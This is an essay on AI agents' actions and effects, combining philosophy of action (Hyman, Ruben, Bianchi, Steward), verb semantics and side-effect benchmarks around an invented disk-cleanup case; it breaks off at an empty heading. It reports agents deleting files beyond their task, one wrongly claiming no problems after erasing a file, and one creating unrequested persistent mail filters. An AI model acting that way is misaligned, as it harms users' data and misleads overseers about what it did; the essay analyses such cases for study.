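# Which effects belong to an AI agent's actions, and which of them it intended

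## Actions, effects and the case used throughout

An action is something that someone or something does, and its effects are whatever happens because of it. A person who switches on a lamp also uses electricity, warms the room a little and perhaps wakes someone in the next bed. Philosophers of action ask which of these things the person caused and which the person intended. Linguists ask the same question when they work out what verbs like "break" and "push" imply about the object, and courts ask it when harm follows someone's action. Computer scientists have recently had to ask it about programs built on language models. After such a program has worked in a computer system for an hour or two, someone has to establish which differences in the system came from the program and which of those it intended.

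### Basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* begins with a fire burning a log, where the fire is active and the log is passive. The *agent* is the thing that acts, and the *patient* is the thing it acts on. Ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a sense that a fire does not, and a long tradition reserves a still narrower sense for what people do intentionally, such as knitting a sweater. People disagree about which of these senses applies to software.

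Things also happen to agents without their doing anything. If a sleeper's arm goes up because someone tickles him, he has not raised it. (Wittgenstein asked what is left over when we subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it.) Similarly, a program that stops because the machine lost power has not done anything.

A *state* is how things are at a time, an *event* is something that happens, and a *change* is a difference between how a thing is at one time and how it is later. A *cause* is what brings about an event or a state. The traditional view counts actions as events, partly because events seem to be what stand in causal relations. For example, a burglar's entry into a house causes the owner to turn on a light, which startles the burglar. Some philosophers prefer to call actions processes, since an action under way can speed up, slow down or never finish. Whether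 acting on a thing always means causing a change in it is disputed, so the definition of action above does not mention change.

Computer scientists often write one step of an agent's work as a triple, $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$: the state, the action and the next state. The triple doesn't show whether the action caused the change between the two states. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses this notation, and in one of its test environments a conveyor belt moves by one square after every action, so the state changes even when the agent's action is to do nothing.

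Whether something counts as a change also depends on what the state includes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a spinning fan, which can be represented as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. Similarly, if a program deletes a 1 GB file from a disk and writes a different 1 GB file, the amount of free space stays the same but the list of files changes.

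People can describe what someone does in several ways. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who pumps water into a house by working a lever up and down. The water is poisoned, as he knows, so he also poisons the people inside. His movements scare a squirrel too. Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that he performs a single action, which is intentional under some descriptions (pumping, poisoning) and not under others (scaring a squirrel). Their opponents count pumping, poisoning and scaring the squirrel as separate actions, and both views have awkward consequences. For sorting effects, it is enough to recognize that there are several true descriptions of what he did, and that we must specify one before we can say whether he meant to do it.

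### What an AI agent is

In philosophy, an agent is whoever acts. In the common law of agency, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, under the principal's control and with power to affect the principal's legal relations. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) compare this with a standard textbook definition from computer science, in which a rational agent should select the action it can expect to do best on its performance measure, given what it has perceived and already knows. That definition does not require a principal. Commercial AI agents somewhat resemble agents in the legal sense because they carry out a user's instructions, but Desai and Riedl advise against applying agency law to them directly, since they are software.

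The programmer Simon Willison's working definition is that an agent of this kind runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also distinguishes agents from workflows. The model determines which tool an agent uses next, whereas a workflow follows code that a developer wrote in advance.

A large language model takes in text and puts out text, so it can't delete a file unless another program acts on its output. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes that program, called the harness. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a file editor or a shell (the program that runs typed commands). The model replies with a *tool call*, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The harness may ask the user to approve the call before running the tool. It then returns the tool's output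 to the model, which issues another call or finishes. A session can repeat this loop hundreds of times. OpenAI's *function calling* guide gives developers the same sequence. In its example, the model outputs a call for the weather in Paris, and the developer's application runs the code that fetches it. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) compares tools to sensors and effectors, since some let the agent perceive part of the world and others let the agent change it.

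Several steps therefore lie between what the model writes and what changes on a disk, and the two may not match. Zhong and colleagues collected a report of an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, because a shell reads an unescaped tilde as that directory. They also describe a hypothetical agent that runs an ordinary build command on a project with a malicious component. The build script reads the user's SSH key (a login credential) and alters the shell's configuration, but the text of the command shows neither effect. The agent's own account can also be wrong. In another of their reports, an agent announced that no problems had occurred just after erasing a file.

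The *trace* is the record of the agent's inputs, any reasoning text, its tool calls and the responses to them. A change that does not appear in any response will not be in the trace.

### Three senses of "side effect"

Programmers, AI safety researchers and moral philosophers all talk about side effects, and they mean different things by it.

In programming, a function or command has a side effect if it does anything observable besides reading its inputs and returning a value. Examples include changing a variable that belongs to another part of the program, writing to a disk and printing on a screen. Roughly, any change outside the program counts, whether or not anyone wanted it. Deleting files is a side effect of a delete command, even though it is the command's whole purpose.

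In AI safety the term covers changes that nobody asked for, and usually unwelcome ones. Amodei and colleagues introduced the problem with a fictional robot whose job is to move a box across a room. A vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because a reward that mentions one aspect of a room expresses indifference to everything else in it. Krakovna and colleagues speak of "unnecessary disruptions" and set the vase beside an omelette. Breaking a vase and breaking eggs are both irreversible, but the agent can reach its destination without the first and cannot make an omelette without the second. Their proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

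$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the new state deviates from a *baseline* state $s'$ used for comparison, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking through the vase, but not the reward for making the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues call this distinguishing intended from unintended effects. The intention here is the designer's, as expressed in the task reward.

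Later work moved the boundary from the designer's reward to the user's wishes. On the definition in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), a negative side effect occurs when an agent alters features of its environment that the user does not expect or desire to be changed. Current benchmarks for tool-using agents replace the user's state of mind with a list of permissions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) takes the set of successful writes $W(\tau)$ in a trace $\tau$ and removes those that the user authorised, together with a few bookkeeping writes:

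$$CD(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

Any change outside the authorised set is "collateral damage". Across 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and 11 models, 15.2% of runs caused some. That figure depends partly on how ambiguous requests were scored. When a request was ambiguous, such as one to forward Alice's email when two emails fit, no changes were authorised, so any write before a clarifying question counted as a violation. Of the runs on these requests, 38.8% failed this test, against an average of 8.4% on the other kinds of task. The measure ignores reads, failed calls and calls that change nothing.

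Some benchmarks draw the line elsewhere. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also counts an unauthorised read of a sensitive location, such as a folder of login keys, although reading a file need not alter it. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls an outcome "unintended" if it falls outside the scope the user intended, on a reasonable reading of the instruction. Deleting temporary files that a task generated may be part of the request, while deleting unrelated files from the same folder is "unintended excess". The label applies even if the agent appears to delete those unrelated files on purpose.

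Moral philosophers use the agent's own plan to distinguish intended effects from side effects. They usually do this when discussing the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is sometimes permissible to bring about as a side effect a harm that it would be wrong to bring about as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* compares a bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve with one who attacks a military target, foreseeing that civilians will die. Even if both kill the same number of civilians, the deaths are a side effect only for the second bomber, because they contribute nothing to his plan. Regret does not turn a means into a side effect. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life may regret removing it, but that is still how she saves the patient. A side effect in this sense is an effect that was neither the agent's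 end nor its means, whether or not the agent foresaw it.

The same change can be a side effect in the safety sense but an intended effect in the ethical sense. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workspaces, includes a task in which the user wanted a one-time cleanup of a Gmail account. Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 persistent filters, which keep handling mail after the cleanup is over. Nobody had asked for them, so they are side effects by the safety definition. But an agent does not create that many filters by accident. The benchmark did not test for purpose, but the natural reading is that the filters were the agent's means of getting the mailbox clean or keeping it clean. If so, they were intended effects in the ethical sense. A better name for what the safety benchmarks count is *unrequested change*, meaning a change that the instruction neither asked for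 nor implied. "Side effect" can then be reserved for its ethical sense.

### The disk case

The following case is invented. A company's server makes a backup every night, and the backup needs room. An AI agent's task is to raise the server's free space to at least 30 GB before the backup starts.

| Time | Event | Free space |
|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | The server is short of space | 5 GB |
| Between 01:00 and 02:00 | The agent lists several folders and sets a permission on a file that already had that permission | 5 GB |
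| 02:00 | The agent deletes a 26 GB cache | 31 GB |
| 02:30 | A scheduled job, which is not part of the agent, deletes 8 GB of old logs | 39 GB |
| 03:00 | The space is still free | 39 GB |
| Later | A colleague fills the space with new software, and the backup fails | Too little for the backup |

A report service had been using the cache. After the deletion it fails for 40 minutes.

Real incidents have much the same elements. Qu and colleagues casually asked four coding agents to tidy up a directory of five files. Two were trash, two belonged to the project, and the fifth, an old-looking file called .env.old, held the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted it. Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files, excluding those where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. Of the 207 that described actual harm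 or a demonstrated attack, 39% involved deletion. People rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong, so the reports show what kinds of trouble occur but are weak evidence of how often.

The disk case is milder than the lost credentials, which makes it harder to sort. The agent had to remove something, and a cache was a sensible place to look for space because it holds copies that a program keeps for speed. The agent met its target at 02:00, but a backup failed later that night.

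The case raises three questions. The first is what the agent changed. Some of its calls only read information, one set a permission to the value it already had, and one deleted 26 GB, while free space rose by 34 GB between 01:00 and 03:00. The second is which of these later states are effects of its actions: the 39 GB free at 03:00, the 40 minutes without reports, the space where the colleague put the software, and the failure of the backup. The third is which of its effects the agent intended. It was trying to free up space, but the table does not show whether it knew what the cache was for.

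## Whether acting is always causing a change

According to one view in the philosophy of action, acting is simply causing a change. If so, the AI agent in the disk case either changed something or was not acting when it listed folders and set a permission that was already in place.

### The view

The view concerns action in the broad sense in which a fire acts on a log. Bianchi (2024), in *Causers, Causes, and Doers*, calls the view deflationary because it doesn't require an agent to intend what it does, or even to guide or control it.

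In *Norm and Action* (1963), the philosopher G. H. von Wright distinguished an action's *result* from its *consequences*. The result is the change that must occur for it to be an action of that kind, so a death is the result of a killing. Anything the death then causes, such as grief, is a consequence. Alvarez and Hyman adopted these terms in *Agents and their Actions* (1998) and defined an action as the causing of an event by an agent, or by several agents jointly. On their definition, the event is the action's result.

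Hyman, in *Three Fallacies about Action*, puts the same idea in terms of change. When Paul melts a knob of butter in a pan, the butter's melting is the change and Paul's action is his causing of it. Paul is the agent and the butter is the patient, but these are roles, not kinds of thing. A boxer is the agent of the punches he lands and the patient of those he takes. Hyman wants to show how action, causation and change fit together. He doesn't claim to have broken action down into simpler parts, since causation and change are no simpler than action.

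On this account, agents cause the results of their actions but do not normally cause the actions. Earlier defenders of "agent causation", such as Richard Taylor, held that agents do cause their actions, and Alvarez and Hyman argue that this leads to a regress. Suppose that when Ann raises her arm, she causes her action. If her causing of it is also an action, she must cause that too, and cause her causing of it, and so on, so that raising an arm once requires infinitely many actions. If her causing of it is not an action, something must distinguish the causings that are actions from those that aren't. Intention can't distinguish them, because an intentional action would have to be one that Ann caused intentionally, so her causing of it would count as an action and the series would start again.

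Alvarez and Hyman think an ambiguity makes the mistake tempting. "A movement of Ann's arm" can mean her moving her arm or the arm's moving. When she raises her arm, her action is a movement in the first sense, and she causes a movement in the second sense, the arm's rising. Someone who confuses the two senses may conclude that she causes her action.

Davidson thought that in cases like this one, raising an arm and the arm's rising are the same event. Alvarez and Hyman reply that causing an event can't be the same thing as the event, any more than making a pot is the same thing as the pot. Jennifer Hornsby once proposed instead that the raising is a separate event, inside the body, that causes the rising. But then nobody could see an action without special apparatus, and people do see each other salute and dive into pools. Alvarez and Hyman conclude that an action is the exercise of a power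 to cause an event, not an event itself.

One odd-looking consequence is that actions often have only rough times and places. If a queen poisons a king on Tuesday in Elsinore and he dies on Thursday in Horsholm, then she killed him that week, in Denmark. We can say exactly when she poured the poison and when he died, but the killing has no time more exact than that week.

Steward (2014), in *Causing Things and Doing Things*, agrees that actions are causings but is more willing to call them events. In her example, a carriage moves inside a printer and ink passes onto paper, and these movements help cause the page to emerge. But printing the page is something the whole printer does, and anyone looking in its direction can see it. Similarly, when someone raises her arm, the raising happens where she is, not at some point in her nervous system.

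### The argument from verbs

The main argument for the view comes from grammar. Verbs such as "open", "melt", "burn", "tear" and "move" can be used with or without an object. "Paul melted the butter" describes what Paul did, and "the butter melted" describes what happened to the butter. Linguists call this the causative alternation. Hyman argues that the same explanation covers all these pairs, so that to melt something is to cause it to melt, and to open something is to cause it to open. He says that there is no other plausible account of what the verbs mean or how their two uses connect, and that every dictionary gives much the same explanation.

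In *Causing and Doing*, David-Hillel Ruben (2018), the view's most persistent critic, accepts the alternation as an indisputable fact about language. But he thinks it is a controversial question in philosophy whether "Paul caused the butter to melt" is a good paraphrase of "Paul melted the butter." The two sentences mean the same only if whoever melts butter is a cause of its melting, and whoever causes butter to melt melts it. In *Doing and Causing*, Ruben (2018) accepts the first condition, and his main objection concerns the second.

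Some verbs fit the pattern without alternating. We can't say "Abel killed" to mean that he died, but "Cain killed Abel" still means that Cain caused Abel's death. "Murdered" adds that he did it wickedly or unlawfully. "Cain kicked Abel" is harder to fit to the pattern, because to kick someone is to strike him with one's foot, a definition that includes no change caused by the kicker. Hyman replies that no single formula works for all action verbs and that some are harder to put into other words than others.

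This is a weak reply, since he doesn't analyze "kick". Steward is more helpful on the similar case of "push", which certainly doesn't mean "cause to push". A successful push usually moves the object, and an unsuccessful one at least moves the pusher's muscles and tendons. The same is true of kicking, because nobody can kick without moving a foot. But this saves the view by finding a change in Cain. "Kick" doesn't imply that Abel changed, whereas "melt" does imply that the butter changed. So the argument from verbs is strong for verbs like "melt", but it supports a weaker conclusion for verbs like "kick".

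### Preventing, thinking and failing

Someone who holds her breath may do it deliberately, according to a plan, and with some effort, and the result is that a certain motion in her body doesn't occur. Hyman admits that we might well call this an action in the right context, but he excludes it from his definition because she is preventing change, not causing it. Prevention does count when it works through some other change. If I stop a bath from overflowing by closing the tap, I have acted, because the tap closed. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that locks an unlocked file so that another program can't delete it has caused a change, but merely keeping the lock in place would not count.

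Hyman acknowledges that his definition is a simplifying model, which separates causing from preventing more sharply than ordinary thought does. That is reasonable for a model, but it means that breath-holding can't be evidence for the definition, and anyone who is confident that breath-holding is an action should conclude that acting is not always causing a change. A defender might answer that holding one's breath involves tightening muscles, which is a change. This seems right for the first second, but less obviously right after thirty seconds, when the muscles are already tight.

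Omissions raise the same difficulty. Alvarez and Hyman say that failing to do something is not an action, even if one fails on purpose. But when a cook burns a sauce by forgetting to take it off the hob, letting it burn is an action if it amounts to causing the sauce to burn, and otherwise it isn't. They don't settle whether it does, but say that if the word "cause" has vague boundaries, the word "action" has the same ones.

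Hyman also sets aside thinking, such as running through a tune in one's head. Carl Ginet, in *On Action* (1990), had used such a case as a counterexample. A person who silently says the French word "peu" to herself performs a mental act, but according to Ginet the act doesn't contain one event that causes another. He contrasts it with calling up someone's face to remember his name, where one mental event does lead to another. Steward replies that silently saying a word may well have a result, the experience of almost hearing it. I can say "peu" silently without doing anything else first, but the same is true of raising my arm, and Ginet himself finds causal structure in bodily movements like that.

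Ginet also objected that if every act divides into a smaller act and its result, then the smaller act must divide in the same way, and so on without end. Steward agrees that this would be hopeless, but she thinks it is a problem only if another event must always cause the result. If the agent causes the result, no smaller act is needed.

Failed attempts are harder, because the change the agent wanted doesn't happen. Steward imagines someone who tries to raise her right leg after a spinal anaesthetic, but the leg doesn't move. If trying to act is already acting, as Ginet held, then she has acted without causing the leg to rise. The obvious answer, found in Ginet's own remarks, is that she has still gone beyond planning and made some change. Presumably something happened in her brain that would normally have moved the leg.

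But the patient may never have heard of neurons. If she can act without knowing of anything she caused, it is hard to see how causing can be part of the idea of acting. Steward answers that the idea does include causing, and that we have to discover whether a failed attempt is an action at all. Hornsby, for one, had denied that it is. The reasons for thinking that it is come from experience. With her eyes closed, the patient may be astonished to find that her leg hasn't moved, since trying felt so much like succeeding. We also know from physiology that the anaesthetic blocks only the later part of the process. Someone who learns why the attempt counts as an action thereby learns that it caused something.

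I find this persuasive as a defence of the concept, but we can't learn much about particular cases from the view. We can't infer anything about the leg from "She tried to raise her leg", and the change that it does imply may be one that neither she nor an onlooker could identify. Similarly, when a system refuses a delete command, something happens, because the attempt produces an error message, but the file is still there.

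### Doing things directly

Another objection is that it seems odd to talk of causing when someone acts directly. A woman who moves her hand with a system of pulleys causes it to move. If she just moves it, it would be strange to say that she caused it to move, and some philosophers have inferred that she didn't. Hyman answers with a point from Paul Grice, who noticed that a remark can be misleading or peculiar without being false. Nobody who knows that a man has finished his dinner would say that he has begun it, but he has. Hyman thinks it is likewise strange but true to say that the woman caused her hand to move. For anyone who still objects to the word "cause", he suggests saying that she *brings it about* that her hand moves. He doesn't think this concession is necessary, and it would change only the wording of the view.

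H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed in *Causation in the Law* that when someone handles an object directly, we say "he pushed it", "he broke it" or "he bent it", and don't mention causes. We say that someone caused a fire when his action led to it under normal conditions, and they thought we understand such cases by analogy with the direct ones. Steward calls the direct cases *simple doings*. If simple doings involve no causation, then causing is an extension of doing, and the view that acting is always causing a change gets the order of explanation wrong.

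Steward replies that the direct cases are causal too, and that they look simple because they are hard to interfere with. To stop someone from bending a bar, you more or less have to stop the person. To stop someone from starting a fire, you can throw water on the fuel or smother it with a blanket, because the person's success also depends on how the fuel behaves. This difference explains why we talk differently about the two cases, so we need not suppose that only one of them is causal.

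Steward suspects that a theory of causation also influenced Hart and Honoré. They followed John Stuart Mill in thinking that each instance of causation must fall under some generalization, even a rough one, and there is no generalization that people like Ann produce events like this one. Steward thinks generalizations matter when we ask which factors cause something like cancer, because a factor with no regular connection to cancer is ruled out. She thinks they don't matter when we ask who or what produced a particular event. In an example she takes from Sterling Lamprecht, someone hears a knock at the door and wants to know who is there. A law about the sounds wood makes when struck would not answer that question. Similarly, an auditor who asks what deleted the old logs at 02:30 wants to know which particular thing did it, and "the scheduled job" is an answer.

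### The hired killer

Ruben's objection starts from the difference between a *doer*, who performs an action, and a *causer*, who causes its result. Bianchi sets it out as follows:

1. If acting is causing change, then doers and causers correspond one to one.
2. Doers and causers do not correspond one to one.
3. So acting is not causing change.

A one-to-one correspondence between causers and doers means that every causer is a doer and every doer is a causer. In the counterexample, a businesswoman hires a hitman to kill her enemy. Ruben says that she caused the death but did not do the killing, so there are two causers, the businesswoman and the hitman, but only one doer, the hitman.

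Choosing a particular sense of "cause" to exclude the businesswoman doesn't seem to save the view. On the theories of J. L. Mackie and David Lewis, any factor in an event's causal history is *a* cause of it, so the businesswoman counts, and so do the gun's manufacturer and the Earth, whose gravity acted on the bullet. If the doer has to be *the* cause, then who counts as the doer can depend on what we want to know, because that can affect which cause we single out. A government may blame inflation for people's loss of purchasing power while the unions blame the government. But Ruben says an action comes with its doer, so who fired the gun doesn't depend on who is asking.

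Hyman would accept that the businesswoman killed her enemy, just as we say that Louis XIV built Versailles and that Hitler bombed London. Someone who insists that she didn't "strictly speaking" kill him means only that she didn't do it with her own hands. This account fits how we use "kill" and "build", but it doesn't work for every verb. In Bianchi's example, Eric cooks a meal and Jane eats it. Eric helped to cause Jane to be fed, but we can't say that he ate her dinner.

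Bianchi's own reply is that "causing" covers two things. One is a relation between events or states, the kind Lewis and Mackie had in mind. Germany's invasion of Poland on 1 September 1939 caused the French declaration of war on 3 September, but it makes no sense to ask on which day the invasion stood in that relation to the declaration. The relation is also the same in every case. Philosophers usually explain it by asking what would have happened without the cause, which is why it is often called dependence.

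The other is *production*, which one thing does to another. It takes time, and the producer can stop partway. Its many varieties include pushing, scraping, carrying and burning. Production always involves a causal relation, but not the other way round. The acting-causing view is about causers, a word Bianchi reserves for things that produce changes, so events and facts can be causes but not causers.

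This gives two ways to reply to Ruben's argument about Eric. The first is that Eric can be a cause of Jane's being fed without being a causer of the changes that make up eating, which include chewing and swallowing. In that case the second premise is false. The second is that even if Eric did bring about the result of Jane's eating, he did so by cooking, which is not a way of eating. In that case an action's result can have several causers, only one of whom is the doer, and the first premise is false.

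The second answer relies on an amendment that Bianchi needs for a different reason. Imagine that a ball travels along exactly the same path on two occasions, once because someone kicked it and once because someone threw it. If only results distinguish one kind of action from another, kicking the ball and throwing it ought to be the same. So Bianchi adds a condition about how the agent brings the result about. An agent $A$ is the doer of an action of type $F$ only if:

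1. $A$ brings about changes characteristic of the result of $F$-ing, and
2. the way in which $A$ does so is "sufficiently process specific to count as $F$-ing".

Bianchi accordingly changes the criterion for when two actions are the same. Alvarez and Hyman counted two actions as the same if and only if their results were the same event. Bianchi also requires that the result be brought about in the same way.

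One might object that the results were different all along, because a kick involves a foot moving and a throw involves a hand moving. Bianchi answers that we would need a theory of results to decide this, and that a difference in the results might come from a difference in how the two people produced them. The first point is fair, but the amendment is useful even if the objection is right, because the amendment is what explains why Eric didn't eat the meal.

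Bianchi's argument has two limits. It assumes that things have real causal powers and does not try to persuade anyone who thinks that causation is only a relation between events. The amended condition also presupposes that we know what $F$-ing is, as Bianchi acknowledges. This is no problem for eating or driving. But "killing" hardly restricts the means, so the condition does not clearly settle whether the businesswoman killed her enemy. Bianchi switches to the meal example partly because cases of killing bring in disputes about responsibility. Still, not everything that leads to a death kills. If a tyrant orders the execution of everyone who has a certain harmless virus, the infection leads to their deaths, but the virus does not kill them.

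Ruben's argument refutes the claim that anyone who is in any sense a cause of a result has performed the action. It does not refute the converse, that everyone who performs the action causes its result, which Ruben accepts for verbs like "melt". He does not conclude that we should repair the definition. According to Marras's review of Ruben's *Action and Its Explanation*, Ruben regards action as a basic category that we can't construct out of events and causation.

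In the disk case, the person who gave the agent its task is a cause of the cache's disappearance, because the cache wouldn't have been deleted without the task. But that doesn't mean this person deleted the cache.

### Unfinished actions

Stout (2010), in *What are you causing in acting?*, rejects a different part of the view, which he attributes to Alvarez and Hyman. He denies that what an agent is doing, in acting in a certain way, is causing an event of a corresponding type. But Stout (2007), in *Two ways to understand causality in agency*, defends a causal account of agency based on Aristotle. Its central notion is a process in which something realizes a potential, which he contrasts with the familiar picture of a network of causal links. Hornsby, in *Actions and Activity*, also argues that we can understand human action only as process or activity.

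Interrupted actions show why the choice between events and processes matters. Suppose a program is deleting a folder of 1,000 files and the power fails after 400. The program was deleting the folder, but the corresponding event, the folder's disappearance, never happened. If deleting a folder just is causing that event, it is hard to say what the program was doing a moment before the power failed. It had caused 400 smaller events, but those correspond to deleting individual files rather than the folder.

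Defenders of the view can accept this without giving up much, because Bianchi already describes production as a process with stages, which can stop before it is complete. They can say that someone who is performing an action is producing a change, and that someone who has performed it has produced one. They do have to give up the idea that there is always a finished event of the matching type. The difference matters in practice to an auditor, since a trace may contain a command to delete a folder when only some of its files have been deleted.

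### Where the change has to be

A fairly modest version of the view survives these objections. To perform an action of a certain kind, an agent has to produce, or be producing, the change characteristic of that kind, in a way that counts as doing that thing. Producing the change in some other way isn't enough, and neither is being one of its many causes. To accept even this version, we have to either deny that holding one's breath is an action or find some change in it.

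In *Doing*, Baron-Schmitt (2020) argues that events are cases of things doing something, and that defining them as changes is too narrow, partly because it rules out instantaneous events. On his account, causation is fundamentally one thing causing another to do something. Someone who accepts this can still hold that acting is causing, without requiring that it cause a change.

The surviving version does not require the change to be in the patient, the thing acted on. The change is in the patient with "melt", "open" and "kill", because these verbs describe what happens to it. With "kick" and "push", the only guaranteed change is in the agent's own body, and with a failed attempt it may be somewhere in the nervous system. The general claim that acting is causing a change therefore implies only that something changed, and we need the particular verb to know whether it was the patient.

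A running program alters the computer's memory all the time, so every tool call that runs changes something, even one that only lists a folder. Knowing that a call changed something is therefore almost uninformative. If any change is enough for an action, the agent's listing of the folders and its setting of the permission can both count as actions, whether or not any folder or file was different afterwards.

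## Actions on an object that need not change it

Linguists have worked out in some detail which verbs imply a change in the thing acted on. Much of this work starts from Fillmore's *The grammar of 'hitting' and 'breaking'* (1970), which compares two verbs that seem to describe the same sort of forceful action of one thing on another. Levin's *Where Do Verb Classes Come From?* (2009) illustrates the difference. We can say that rocks hit the windshield but luckily didn't damage it, but we contradict ourselves if we say that they broke the windshield but luckily didn't damage it.

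We can also use this test to find out whether other verbs imply a change. We assert that someone did the thing and deny that the change occurred. If that is a contradiction, the change is part of the verb's meaning; otherwise, it is at most a listener's guess. "He hit the windshield with a hammer" suggests damage, but the speaker can add that there wasn't any.

The two verbs also differ in grammar. We can say "the window broke" but not "the window hit", and "I hit him on the leg" but not "I broke him on the leg". According to Levin, "bend", "crack" and "shatter" behave like "break", while "kick", "slap" and "tap" behave like "hit", and languages as different as Berber and Lhasa Tibetan have comparable classes. In *A Lexical Semanticist's Apology*, Beavers (2023) explains that Fillmore analysed "break" as taking a patient, which must be affected, and "hit" as taking a place, where the blow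 lands. (This sense of "patient" is narrower than the philosophers'.) In Beavers's example, someone hits a window with a hammer, and the hammer shatters rather than the window.

There is also some experimental support. *Verbs in the lexicon* (2011) reports that people processed "hit" verbs faster than "break" verbs, as we would expect if the meaning of "break" has an extra component. This evidence is less direct than the contradiction test, since a verb might be quick to process for other reasons.

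The test shows only that someone who says "the rocks hit the windshield" isn't committed to a change in the windshield's condition. The impact presumably still has some physical effect, such as making the glass vibrate.

### Manner and result

Levin and Malka Rappaport Hovav sort many verbs into *manner verbs*, which specify how someone acts, and *result verbs*, which specify what comes of it. In *Lexicalized Manner and Result Are in Complementary Distribution* (Levin and Rappaport Hovav, 2008), the standard example of a manner verb is "wipe", because one can wipe a table and leave it covered in crumbs. "Clean" is a result verb, because one can clean a dress by soaking it, pouring bleach over it or saying "abracadabra", as long as it ends up cleaner. Similarly, "stab" is a manner verb and "kill" is a result verb.

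Manner verbs also involve changes, but of a different kind. When soup warms, one attribute, its temperature, moves along an ordered scale. Levin and Rappaport Hovav call this a *scalar* change. Waltzing involves many movements of the arms and legs, but together they don't raise or lower any one quantity.

More controversially, they claim that no verb encodes both a manner and a result in the same use. They divide a verb's meaning into a general template, such as "x acts" or "x acts, which causes y to become ...", and a specific root. A manner root modifies "acts", and a result root fills the blank after "become". If a root can occupy only one position, no root can express both a manner and a result. A whole sentence can still express both, as in "Pat wiped the table clean."

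Levin and Rappaport Hovav answer the apparent counterexample of "cut", which seems to involve both a sharp edge and a separation, by distinguishing two uses of the verb. If someone cut the rope, the rope came apart, whatever she used. If she cut *at* the rope, she was working on it with a blade, and it may still be in one piece. Dropping an orange onto a blade from high enough can count as cutting the orange, but not as cutting at it. "Clean" also has two uses. When it refers to housework, one can say that she cleaned her room and that it is as dirty as before.

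Beavers and Koontz-Garboden (2020), in *The Roots of Verbal Meaning*, think that some verbs, such as "guillotine", "sauté" and "throw", encode both a kind of action and a result. An earthquake can break a vase but can't wipe a floor, because wiping requires a particular kind of action. They argue that guillotining does too, and that it also implies a result, because even a zombie that survived it would lose its head.

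They also have a good objection to one of the standard tests. We can leave out the object of a manner verb ("Kim scrubbed all night") but not of a result verb ("Kim broke all night"), so linguists treated a verb whose object can be left out as a manner verb. But if we can't leave out the object because the verb implies a result, then a verb that encodes both a manner and a result will also fail the test and look like a pure result verb, so the test can't detect mixed verbs.

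Beavers and Koontz-Garboden seem to have the better case, although it depends on judgments that vary between speakers. For some people "electrocute" implies death, and for others it means something more like "shock". We don't have to settle the dispute to know whether a verb implies that an object changed. A verb that encodes both a manner and a result still implies the result, and "wipe" doesn't imply one on either view.

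### Four levels

Beavers, in *Deriving Aspectual Classes from Scales of Change*, makes finer distinctions, based on how much a verb $P$ implies about where its object ends up. Let $x$ be the object, $e$ the event and $s$ a scale of states that the object could be in. Then $\text{result}(x, s, e, g)$ means that the object reaches state $g$ on the scale as a result of the event. The four levels, from strongest to weakest, are:

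$$\text{result}(x,s,e,g_P) \rightarrow \exists g\,[\text{result}(x,s,e,g)] \rightarrow \Diamond\exists g\,[\text{result}(x,s,e,g)] \rightarrow \exists\theta\,[\theta(x,s,e)]$$

1. **A specific final state.** The object reaches the particular state $g_P$ that the verb picks out. If Alice peels an apple, it ends up without its skin.
2. **Some change.** There is some state that the object reaches, but the verb doesn't say which. If Alice cuts the apple, it could have one cut in it or twenty.
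3. **A possible change.** It is possible (the diamond) that the object reaches some state. If Alice hits the apple, she may or may not bruise it.
4. **No change implied.** The object has some role $\theta$ in the event. If Alice sees the apple, that is all we know about it.

Each level entails the next because the next contains less information. An apple that has reached the fully peeled state has reached some state. If it has reached some state, then it is possible for it to do so. And something that could be changed in an event has at least one role in that event. The reverse entailments don't hold. A hit apple need not have a mark on it, and a cut apple need not be in any particular number of pieces.

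*Argument Realization and Aspect at the Boundaries of Affectedness* (Beavers, 2023) uses a contradiction test to separate the top two levels from the bottom two. Alice can't peel or cut an apple without changing it, but she can hit or see one without changing it. Two further tests separate the levels within each pair. "Alice peeled the apple in five minutes" is natural because peeling has a definite end point, whereas cutting goes more naturally with "for five minutes". And we can say that what happened to the apple is that Alice hit it, but it would be odd to say the same of her seeing it. So something can happen to a thing, in the ordinary sense, without changing it.

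A verb's level depends on what the verb always implies, not on what happens on a particular occasion. "Hit" is still a third-level verb even if Alice hits an apple hard enough to split it.

Beavers later noticed that an object can change and still end up where it started. Someone can ski around and around and finish at the same spot, and a racing car that laps a track must return to its starting point. He therefore revised the top two levels to require a transition away from the initial state, but not necessarily a new state at the end. "Cool" does require a new final state, since soup that is still at its original temperature hasn't just cooled.

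In Korean, a speaker can describe a failed attempt by saying, roughly, "He broke the window, but it was not broken", as long as he was trying to break it. In English, "He broke the window" is true only if the window broke. Beavers and Lee analyze the first clause of the Korean sentence as meaning that the window breaks in every situation that fits his intentions, and the actual situation may not be one of them.

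### Tool calls

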